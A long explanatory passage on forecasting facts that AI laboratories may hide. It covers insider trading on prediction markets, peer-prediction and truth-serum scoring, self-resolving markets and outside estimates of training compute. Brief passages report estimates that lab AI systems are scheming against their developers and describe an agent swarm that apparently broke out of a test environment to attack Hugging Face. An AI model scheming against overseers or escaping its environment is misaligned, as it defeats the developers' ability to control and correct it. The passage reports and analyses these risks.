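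Early experience fitted the theory. Wolfers and Zitzewitz wrote in 2004 that markets on topics with well-informed insiders had "typically failed", and that contracts on the next Supreme Court retirement and the future of the papacy had attracted very little trade. By comparison, a typical event on TradeSports then drew hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Trading volumes are now far larger. The two biggest exchanges are Kalshi, which is federally regulated in the US, and Polymarket, which uses cryptocurrency. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) reports that their combined monthly volume rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that combined monthly volume doubled between May and July. Exploding Topics' *Kalshi vs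 Polymarket* (2026) puts Kalshi alone at $98.2 billion in October. Pew's figures, at least, exaggerate the money at risk because they count every contract at its full $1 payout, so someone who pays 3 cents for a long shot adds a dollar to the volume.

Some of this trade does concern subjects with obvious insiders. Political markets make up 4% of Polymarket's markets and 36% of its volume, according to ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026). Reporters flagged suspicious early bets in markets on the 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran. More than $832 million was traded in those markets, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026).

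The generalisation from 2004 therefore no longer holds in its broad form, but the reasoning behind it is still sound. A market can work despite insiders if enough other people trade for fun or from overconfidence. Questions about Iran can attract such traders because millions of people have opinions about it. Sports has accounted for 80% of volume on Kalshi since July 2024. Wolfers and Zitzewitz noticed that trade fell quickly as contracts became more specialised, and few people bet on a laboratory's server logs for fun. Manifold's question about Russian theft of weights had attracted three traders.

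### Bets from inside AI companies

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report at length. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, had told staff about the firing in an internal message. OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades.

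Wired also published an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. The company can follow Polymarket accounts because every trade appears on a public ledger under a pseudonym. Based on each account's age, trading history and bet sizes, it flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no earlier trades bet a combined $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, another new account bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never traded again.

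These are suspicions, and nobody has publicly connected the dismissed employee with any of the 77 positions. An insider might open a new account, bet heavily and win, but some new accounts do the same by luck. To judge the pattern, one would also need to know how many new accounts bet just as much on the wrong launch dates. The clustering before the browser launch is harder to explain by chance, although one person may have held several of the 13 accounts.

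In a smaller case in December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13, and it released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Drew found in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them.

In the largest case, US prosecutors in May 2026 charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he made over $1.2 million by betting on which people would top Google's 2025 search rankings before the company published them. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*, reports that the bets allegedly followed Google's internal data from October to December. Spagnuolo allegedly first backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then placed new bets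 when the singer D4vd took the lead. Google put him on leave and said that he had used a tool open to all employees.

Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court on September 2 to dismiss the charges, and prosecutors have yet to prove any of them. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), his lawyers argue that the bets were ordinary gambling outside the scope of US commodities law, that a foreigner using a foreign exchange is beyond American jurisdiction, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. They do not flatly deny that he profited from internal information.

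There was only one earlier comparable US prosecution. In April 2026 prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant, with using classified information to make about $409,881 from thirteen Polymarket trades related to the American operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. A judge scheduled his trial for December, according to Law360's *Soldier's Maduro Raid Betting Case Set For December Trial*.

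### The rules and the dispute behind them

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates event contracts. *CFTC Cracking Down on Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (Today's General Counsel, 2026) identifies two main provisions against insider trading. Rule 180.1 uses the "misappropriation" theory from securities law, which makes it illegal to trade on important non-public information in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted the trader with it. An outsider who works out a launch date from job advertisements may bet on it, but an employee who reads it in a confidential memo may not. Section 4c(a)(4) of the Commodity Exchange Act covers information from inside the government.

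The exchanges also have their own rules. Kalshi bans insider trading, and it gave a two-year suspension to a video editor who worked for the YouTube star MrBeast. The editor also had to hand over $5,397.58 in profits and pay a $15,000 penalty, according to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*. Polymarket published stricter rules in March 2026. They forbid trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting by anyone who could influence the outcome (Fortune, 2026).

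A new federal rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. On December 4, 2026, the CFTC also approved a final rule on contracts involving "enumerated activities", but its announcement gave no details (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). By law, these activities include war, terrorism and anything illegal under state or federal law. Stealing model weights is illegal, so the second rule may affect whether a US exchange can offer a contract on such a theft.

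The courts have not settled how far federal authority over event contracts extends. That authority depends on treating the contracts as swaps, a kind of financial contract. *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Manhattan ruled in November 2026 that the sports contracts of one exchange, Novig, are not swaps. The judge also refused to stop New York from applying its gambling laws to them. Spagnuolo's lawyers make a similar argument about bets on search rankings.

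People who defend insider trading on these exchanges say that it makes prices more accurate. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, told Axios that Polymarket "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. JD Supra adds that Rule 180.1 does not expressly prohibit insider trading and that private information has always helped to set prices in futures and swaps markets. Farmers and oil companies, for example, trade on what they know about their own business.

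David Miller, the CFTC's director of enforcement, says insider trading law covers prediction markets. In a March 2026 speech summarised by Sullivan & Cromwell, he called the prohibition "a straightforward application of the law". Opponents of insider trading also point to the money other people lose. In the model above, every dollar an insider makes comes from the dealer or another trader, and enough such losses close the market. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, describes another danger, that an enemy can watch the prices too.

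Insiders contribute less to the price than Coplan's argument suggests, because they make the most money by buying while the price is still wrong. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Six new Polymarket accounts made about $1.2 million on a contract about the strike. Mitts and Ofir report in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* that one of these accounts placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance. The market therefore gave the public only a weak warning, about an hour ahead at best.

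Market prices may become accurate mostly without secret information. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. About 3% of the accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the right answer. The study identified 1,950 accounts, roughly one in 900, as possible users of non-public information. Still, Mitts and Ofir, cited in *ForesightFlow* (2026), estimate suspicious profits on Polymarket at about $143 million over two years.

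### Launch dates and embarrassing facts

The suspicious bets around AI companies concerned release dates, Altman's job and a list of popular searches. All of these were going to become public within days or weeks, mostly because the company intended to publish them. None of the bets was about a backdoor, a stolen model or a failed safety test. The same is true outside AI. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* finds that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a given date. Even the attack on Iran, though closely guarded, was going to become public within hours.

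This partly reflects which questions exchanges offer, since nobody can bet on a question that isn't listed. But an insider with an embarrassing secret would also have less to gain from trading. An employee who knows the date of a launch can buy a contract for 10 cents and collect $1 the same week. An employee who knows that her laboratory hid a serious failure might instead find a contract that pays $1 if someone confirms the failure by December. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that it will come out in time, the contract is worth 30 cents to her, so she should buy at 3 cents but stop at 30. Her trades will not push the price higher than that, however certain she is that the failure happened and however much money she has.

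If she also knows that management has destroyed the records and that only three colleagues saw the test, she may put the chance of confirmation at 1% and expect to profit by selling at 3 cents. An employee who knew that no failure had happened would sell too. A falling price could therefore mean either that no failure happened or that the laboratory has hidden one well.

She could instead buy the contract and then tell a journalist. The market would in effect pay her to expose the failure, which is the strongest argument for insider trading as a way of uncovering secrets. Polymarket's rule against betting by people who can influence the outcome would forbid this. The rule has some justification, because a trader could profit just as much from a forged document that convinced whoever settles the question. Employees have exposed many corporate frauds without such a contract. The risk of being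 caught is also greater for this kind of secret. Hundreds of people may know a launch date, but if only four know about a failed test, an unusual bet would make them obvious suspects.

### Trading to mislead

A laboratory hiding a theft might want the price of a contract on that theft to stay low. Past attempts to manipulate prediction markets have mostly failed. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe political candidates who bet on themselves to create excitement, a researcher who placed random $500 bets on an election market, and another who made large bets on horse races and cancelled them at the last moment. None of them had much lasting effect. In their 2006 model, manipulators are traders willing to accept bad prices, so they lose money to better-informed traders.

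That defence depends on some other trader knowing that the price is wrong. Thousands of people can judge whether a candidate's price is absurd, but the people hiding a theft may be the only ones who know about it. With a disclosure question, the laboratory can even profit from misleading the public. Suppose it sells 50,000 contracts on a confirmed theft at an average of 5 cents. In a market with only a few traders, those sales would push the price close to zero. The laboratory collects $2,500 and keeps it if nothing comes out by the deadline, which it can help to ensure by saying nothing. If the theft does come out, the laboratory owes $50,000, which is small compared with the other costs of such a scandal.

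Disguise is not difficult either. Sethi, in *Trading on Violence*, points out that without identity checks, the six accounts that bet on the Iran strike could all have had the same owner. The lack of checks also makes it easier for traders to create false activity by trading with themselves, or to place orders they don't mean to carry out. ForkLog reports that nine accounts of suspected insiders made more than $2.4 million, almost all from bets on American military operations, and also placed small losing bets, apparently to avoid attention. A concealer could instead imitate an insider, opening a few new accounts and betting heavily that no theft will come to light, to mislead people who watch for suspicious trades.

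The suspicious trades around AI companies look like attempts to make money, not to deceive. Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). The identity data that US exchanges must collect from January should help regulators trace a laboratory's bets on its own secrets. But people who only look up the price won't see that data, and Polymarket's main exchange operates outside CFTC regulation.

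## Can forecasters be rewarded if the truth never comes out?

Brier scores and market payouts both require a known outcome. If nobody ever learns whether a thief copied a laboratory's weights, an organiser cannot score forecasts about the theft itself.

If the organiser pays everyone a flat fee, careless forecasters earn as much as careful ones. If someone can check the truth for a random sample of the questions, the organiser can use ordinary scoring on that sample. Otherwise, the organiser can use peer-based scoring, which rewards people by comparing their reports with other people's. This lets the organiser ask about the theft directly and pay within days. An insider then has no need to lower her answer to allow for the chance that the theft never becomes public, as she would if the question were whether it will be disclosed.

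The crudest method rewards two people when their answers match. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 methods and traces this one to a 2004 computer game in which two players saw the same picture and earned points for typing the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the partner probably doesn't know the species. Matching therefore rewards people for reporting what they expect others to report, which makes it useless for learning a secret. Later methods try to reward people for reporting what they know, even when they expect others to answer differently.

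### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed that each rater simply report what they observed. The organiser uses that report to calculate the probability that another rater observed the same thing, then scores this probability against the other rater's report.

Suppose that 20% of comparable models have backdoors, and that several testers probe one model separately. Each tester notices something odd in 80% of models with a backdoor and in 20% of clean ones. By Bayes' rule, a tester who notices something odd should put the chance of a backdoor at 50%, and the chance that another tester noticed something odd at 50% too. For a tester who notices nothing, the second probability is about 24%. Testers report only "odd" or "nothing", and the organiser fills in the matching probability, 50% or 24%, that another tester noticed something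 odd. Each tester then receives $1 minus the Brier score of that probability.

| What the tester saw | Expected pay for saying "odd" | Expected pay for saying "nothing" |
|---|---|---|
| Something odd | 75 cents | 68 cents |
| Nothing | 75 cents | 82 cents |

In both rows, testers earn the most by reporting honestly, provided the other testers do too. Honest reporting by everyone is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. The result also requires the organiser and the testers to agree on the base rate and on how often testers notice oddities, but nobody knows either number for backdoors in commercial models.

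The game has other equilibria besides honesty. If all the testers say "nothing" whatever they saw, each earns 94 cents, against an average of 80 cents when everyone is honest. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple version of the game over many rounds. The workers could see what each combination of reports would pay, and they quickly settled on false reports that paid more. Their reports were less truthful than those of a comparison group on fixed pay. However, the design made collusion unusually easy, and telling the truth took no effort, which favoured the fixed-pay group.

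Some later designs make honest reporting the equilibrium that pays participants most. Most require each person to answer several similar questions, which might work when testers are examining a batch of twenty models but not when there is only one suspected theft to judge.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec published a method that works without the organiser knowing the base rate. The Bayesian truth serum asks people for their own answer and for the share of respondents they expect to give each answer. A person who gives answer *k* receives:

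Score = ln(*x̄ₖ* / *ȳₖ*) + α × Σⱼ *x̄ⱼ* ln(*yⱼ* / *x̄ⱼ*)

Here *x̄ₖ* is the share of respondents who gave answer *k*, and *ȳₖ* is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. The first term is positive if the person's answer is more common than the group predicted. The second term compares the person's predictions, *yⱼ*, with the actual shares for every answer *j*. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and the positive number α sets its weight.

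This favours honesty because people's own observations affect how common they expect those observations to be. The tester who noticed something odd expects 50% of the others to have noticed it too, but knows that testers who noticed nothing will predict only 24%. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how many people will say "odd", so saying it should earn her a bonus. A tester who noticed nothing can reason the same way about "nothing". Honesty is an equilibrium if the group is large, everyone starts from the same base rate and draws the same conclusion from the same observation, and each person expects the others to be honest.

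Weaver and Prelec tested the method in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2013), mainly by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. People whose pay depended on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items. In another of their experiments, which Lehmann describes, people who had to donate part of their earnings gave 44%. People who answered hypothetically said they would give 77%, or 47% if they had been told that honest answers would earn the most.

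Lehmann thinks most of these studies tested that reassurance more than the formula, because the researchers told participants that honesty paid best without explaining the scoring. He calls this "the intimidation method" and notes that the claim can be false, since honesty pays best only if everyone else is honest too. One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments avoided the problem by giving participants running scores and no reassurance. Those participants also claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on.

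The closest precedent for asking laboratory staff about hidden failures is a 2012 survey in which John and colleagues asked psychologists whether they had used each of ten questionable research practices. Psychologists admitted to slightly more when told that the truth serum rewarded honesty. But respondents were also asked how many of the psychologists who had used a practice would deny it. Lehmann points out that anyone who expects denials has no guarantee that honesty will be rewarded.

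### When the minority is right

The second question in the truth serum can also help to choose an answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed selecting the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, if an organiser asks a large group whether a model has a backdoor, this method selects "yes" when more people answer yes than the group predicted on average.

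| Respondents' own answer | Share of the group | Share they expect to say "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 35% | 40% |
| "No" | 65% | 15% |

The average prediction is 0.35 × 40% + 0.65 × 15%, or about 24%. The actual share is 35%, so "yes" is the surprisingly popular answer, although 65% of the group said "no". With α set to 1, the truth serum would give each person who said "yes" about 0.50 points and each person who said "no" about −0.27.

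For example, suppose everyone knows that 40% of the group would say "yes" if the model had a backdoor and 10% would if it were clean. The majority says "no" in both cases, so a vote doesn't help. Nobody knows which case is real, so sensible predictions fall between 10% and 40%. The share who actually say "yes" will be above the average prediction if the model has a backdoor (near 40%) and below it if the model is clean (near 10%).

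A minority with real information usually knows why the majority disagrees. When Prelec and colleagues asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. People who knew the capital is Harrisburg also knew that Philadelphia was a tempting mistake, so they expected to be outnumbered. Weighting votes by confidence did not help, because the two sides were about equally sure. Prelec and colleagues also proved that no rule using only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even with ideally rational respondents, because two questions with opposite answers can produce identical votes and confidence.

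Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. The art questions, in which art professionals estimated the prices of twentieth-century works, are the most relevant to rare facts such as backdoors. For a work worth $100,000, an individual professional recognised it as expensive about 30% of the time, but the majority did so only about 10% of the time. Everyone knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counts that shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

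Later results are less impressive. Lehmann cites a 2022 study by Wilkening and colleagues that replicated the original findings but found no significant improvement over majority or confidence-weighted voting in its own data. Three other studies found little advantage over simpler methods.

The wording of the question also matters when the fact is rare. If the base rate of theft is 2% and a clue raises the probability to 17%, someone who has the clue should still answer "no" when asked whether a theft probably happened. Everyone would then say "no" and expect others to say the same, so the rule could not distinguish people who have the clue from people who don't. An organiser would do better to ask "Have you seen evidence of a theft?"

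### Reciprocal scoring

The truth serum requires people to choose from a fixed list of answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe a way to get numerical forecasts on questions nobody can settle, such as how many lives a policy would save. They divide forecasters with good track records into two teams. Each person gives a forecast and earns more the closer it is to the other team's median.

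This seems to be the matching game again, with the same bad equilibria. Suppose three people must estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and receive a prize only if their answers agree. They could all say zero and win without doing any research. Karger and colleagues argue that this equilibrium disappears if at least one of the three is known to research every question carefully and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer. The others then have to do the research to match the careful forecaster. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes accuracy as the natural meeting point for forecasters who expect one another to aim for it.

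In an unusually large test of the method in June 2021, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and asked each person ten questions about the end of the month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. Another, the reciprocal scoring group, competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of 17 elite forecasters. The third could win only by lottery. On a scale where lower is better and zero is the lottery group's average error, the median scores were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery. The first two were statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, accuracy prizes had a small but significant lead over reciprocal scoring (−0.61 against −0.51).

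Lehmann objects that the participants were trying to match acknowledged experts rather than a team like their own, so they could reasonably treat the experts' forecasts as close to the truth. The questions were also about public matters, so hardly anyone had to decide whether to reveal something the panel didn't know.

When forecasters are rewarded for predicting another team's median, a forecaster with private information has a reason to ignore it if the other team is unlikely to have it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But for a secret known to a few employees, even a 1% chance per person would be generous, and the whole team would still miss it 61% of the time. An employee who knows about a theft but expects the other team's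 median to be 5% should also answer 5% if she wants the prize.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated in summer 2020 how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

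One forecast in this study could be checked against a reported figure. The forecasters' combined median for deaths in 2020, with no new policy, was 280,000, and the reported total was just under 379,000. That total was within the range they considered plausible, but the gap shows that skilled people can reach similar conclusions, mostly report them honestly, and still be off by a quarter. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nonetheless propose the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for risks to humanity's survival, where there may be no better way to score forecasters.

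### Markets that settle themselves

The teams in reciprocal scoring cannot see each other's forecasts. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, instead let people learn from everyone who came before them. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier probabilities and report their own. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else is paid according to how much they moved the forecast toward the final one:

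Payment = *r* ln(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the previous person's probability, *q* is the participant's own and *r* is the last probability before the market closes. Someone who raises the forecast from 10% to 20% earns 0.21 if the market closes at 40% and loses 0.08 if it closes at 5%. If everyone repeats the opening forecast, all these payments are zero, so participants have much less reason to agree on an uninformative answer.

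When participants can see earlier reports, an early participant can mislead later ones. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the first participant's private evidence could support a belief of only 49% or 99%, and it supports 49%. The next participant has almost no evidence and will trust the first one's report. Under a simpler payment based only on closeness to the final forecast, the first participant scores −0.693 for honestly reporting 49% and a better −0.055 for falsely reporting 99%, because the false report also raises the final forecast.

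Srinivasan and colleagues score people only against someone who arrives much later. By then, many others have added evidence of their own, so an early lie has little effect on the final forecast. People who arrive too late to be scored this way receive the flat fee. The paper proves that honesty is then an equilibrium under several conditions. Everyone must be rational, be indifferent to risk and start from the same base rate. Each person's evidence must also add a minimum amount of information and be independent of other people's evidence once the truth is fixed.

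### Does the final price mean anything?

John Maynard Keynes compared investing in shares to a newspaper competition in which readers win by guessing which faces other readers will find prettiest. A self-resolving market, which is settled by its own final price, seems to reward the same kind of guessing. In an ordinary market, someone who pays 90 cents for a contract on whether a model's weights were stolen loses money if officials later establish that there was no theft. In a self-resolving market, the same buyer profits if the price closes at 95 cents, whether or not the weights were stolen. Lehmann calls a related design, in which people trade until a random closing time, "a bubble without a fundamental value".

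Srinivasan and colleagues reply that the last participant has seen everyone else's reports and therefore knows more than any earlier participant. With enough independent evidence, the last participant's belief will be close to the truth, so predicting that belief is nearly the same as predicting the truth.

In *From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence*, Osipov and Osipov (2022) instead describe a play-money market that ends with a random draw. If the final price is 70 cents, every contract has a 70% chance of paying out. A trader who thinks a price of 30 cents is too low can buy contracts and then publish the evidence for a higher price. If the evidence convinces others, the price rises and the trader expects a profit. Osipov and Osipov argue that this behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, as long as no individual can control the final price.

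Both replies depend on evidence reaching the market. But an insider at a laboratory may not be able to publish a server log without breaking the law or revealing who she is. If she raises the forecast from 10% to 60% without explanation, and later participants assume she is a prankster and move it back to 10%, she loses 0.55 even though she was right. Whoever is hiding the theft can publish a reassuring technical report without such risks.

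The experiments don't settle the dispute. Lehmann describes one from 2020 in which Ahlstrom-Vij asked people to estimate the share of black balls in an urn. Each person saw a few draws and the market price. Self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones, but many participants failed a comprehension check and may not have understood that their market was different. The participants also held separate, reliable samples from the urn, as the theory requires. In a 2012 experiment with 78 people, Slamka and colleagues found that self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

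### Rumours, blanks and convenient silence

A self-resolving market requires participants to have independent evidence, which they may lack if they have all heard the same rumour about an AI company. Suppose the rumour should raise the probability that a model's weights were stolen from 2% to 17%. If three participants have heard it, and each assumes the earlier ones had separate evidence, they will raise the forecast to 17%, then 67%, then 95%. If the market closes there, all three make a profit. Traders in an ordinary market could make the same mistake, but they would eventually lose money at settlement if the rumour was false.

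The surprisingly popular rule has a similar weakness. The 35% who said "yes" in the backdoor example might be engineers who inspected the model, or they might all have believed the same false post. The post's readers could easily expect 40% of people to say "yes", while people who never saw it expect 15%. The figures would be the same in both cases, so the rule would give the same answer. Correlated errors also harm a plain average, but here the average would have stayed below 50%.

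Respondents often have no private information. Outsiders asked whether a model has been stolen may know only the base rate and the company's statement, so they have no private observations for a scoring method to reward. Paying for effort may help if there is something to find. In an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee that Lehmann describes, people guessed which of two boxes was the "true" one, and could do extra work to draw marbles from it before answering. People whose pay depended on other people's answers did more of this work than people on fixed pay, though less than people who bet on the actual box, and the extra work improved their accuracy. But the experimenters had made sure there were marbles to draw, whereas the public has no access to a laboratory's private logs.

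Laboratory employees do have private information, but they may also care about the answer, whereas most of the theory assumes that respondents care only about their reward. A safety team whose jobs depend on the next release would rather have everyone say "nothing", and under basic peer prediction that answer can also earn the highest reward. Even an outside group could distort the surprisingly popular rule. In a group of 1,000 with the same answers as in the backdoor example, suppose that 133 of the people who said "no" falsely predicted that everyone would say "yes". The average predicted share of "yes" answers would rise to just above 35%, and the rule's answer would change to "no" even though no votes had changed. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging such manipulation with the truth serum, which heavily penalises bad predictions, but a company hiding a backdoor might willingly accept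 the penalty.

Lehmann concludes that nobody should yet adopt these methods in science, policy or business, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves call experimental tests the most important next step. For AI, the best candidates for such tests are groups of people who each examine the same model separately, because they have observations of their own to report. Forecasters with only public information are much less suitable. If a theft left no trace they can see, they can all honestly answer 2%, match the other team's median exactly and win the full reciprocal-scoring prize, even though the theft happened.

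## How accurate are outside experts about what laboratories conceal?

An outside expert usually has the same evidence about a laboratory as the crowd, but can infer more from it. Someone who knows how many chips a company has, how fast they run and how engineers normally use them can estimate the size of a model the company has never described. Checking such estimates is harder, because laboratories rarely publish the true figures.

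In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, published an unusually full set of estimates in *My picture of the present in AI* (Greenblatt, 2026). He compared the post to a scenario forecast, "but for the present (which is already uncertain!)". He gave most of his guesses without arguments and expected some of them to be wrong.

### A forecast of the present

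Greenblatt estimated that AI tools helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as working about 1.6 times as fast would, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. Estimates of how many times as long their current work would take without AI might be higher, from 3 to 20, because people have moved toward tasks that AI does well. He thought AI progress as a whole had sped up by a factor of only 1.15 or 1.2, because engineering is just part of a laboratory's labour, experiments also need computing power, and larger training runs and more data contribute to progress.

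Two other guesses concerned misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developer doesn't want. Greenblatt gave about a 0.5% chance that the best internal systems were scheming against their developer in a moderately coherent way. He gave about an 8% chance that some copies of those systems had seriously pursued a strongly misaligned objective that no human had tried to give them.

Anthropic has since released evidence related to the first guess. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how a laboratory divides its computing power, and includes a snapshot of all three inside the company. But the share of research that AI performs differs from Greenblatt's speed-up. AI could do most of the work in a laboratory without making it much faster,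 if much of that work is code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. The tools also improved after April, so a large effect in the autumn would not prove that 1.6 was too low in the spring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed research acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026, and the same problem of dates applies to its assessment.

Nobody can usefully score Greenblatt's estimate of 0.5%. Even if someone later proved that no system was scheming in April, his Brier score would be 0.000025, hardly different from the 0.0025 of a colleague who had said 5%. Greenblatt also thought that he could probably lower the number if he knew more about how the company had trained and tested its model. That is not a reason to lower it now. Suppose a thorough look at the records would reduce the probability to 0.1% in 99 cases out of 100 and raise it to 40% in the remaining case.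 The average would still be about 0.5%.

The attack on Hugging Face in July makes Greenblatt's 8% look less alarmist than it might have seemed at the time. He thought the danger came mostly from large systems of agents running for a long time, and the attackers were a group of agents, which Metaculus' question calls a "swarm". But his guess required the agents to pursue a goal that nobody had assigned. If they broke out of a test environment to finish the task they were given, they used forbidden means, but the attack doesn't fit his description. He was also writing about the systems that existed at the start of April, so the July attack doesn't show that such an incident had already happened.

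Greenblatt did better on a technical matter. He expected pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to account for much of the improvement in the two companies' next models, Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. In November, OpenAI published figures on how badly 13 of its models predicted a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Pretraining at OpenAI had therefore begun to improve about seven times as fast shortly before Greenblatt wrote.

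But a laboratory can improve pretraining with a larger run or with better methods, and Greenblatt's wording covered both. To tell them apart, an outsider needs to know how much computing went into the model.

### Estimating a training run from outside

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training a model. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, describes three ways to estimate it. The method that uses hardware multiplies four numbers:

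Training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs because the chips spend time waiting for data. OpenAI said that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for about 2,500 days. At a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

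If the model's size is public, it is better to count the operations directly:

Training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's learned numbers, and tokens are the small pieces of text it reads. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes another four. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count.)

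When a company publishes neither kind of detail, Epoch can estimate a model's compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute and reads off how much compute would normally produce the model's score. It then takes the median across tests.

Greenblatt used hardware for Mythos. He first guessed about 10²⁷ operations, based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing power, then edited the post to say perhaps 5 × 10²⁶. The revised figure begins with Rainier, an Amazon computing cluster that had about 500,000 Trainium2 chips in November 2025. At 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations in a month at full speed. Greenblatt supposed that Anthropic used a third of them for three months at 30% utilisation:

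1.7 × 10²⁷ × 3 × ⅓ × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10²⁶

A reader used similar facts and more generous assumptions, and replied that 10²⁷ seemed reasonable after all. The table compares the two calculations with two invented extremes.

| Assumptions | Share of Rainier's chips | Months | Utilisation | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented high case | All | 3 | 40% | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Greenblatt's reader | 60% | 3 | 40% | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
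| Greenblatt | 33% | 3 | 30% | 5.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Invented low case | 10% | 2 | 25% | 8.5 × 10²⁵ |

The highest answer is 24 times the lowest, although everyone agrees about the cluster. All four rows also assume that Anthropic trained with 8-bit numbers. Chips of this generation run about half as fast with the more precise 16-bit numbers, so using those instead could alone halve every result.

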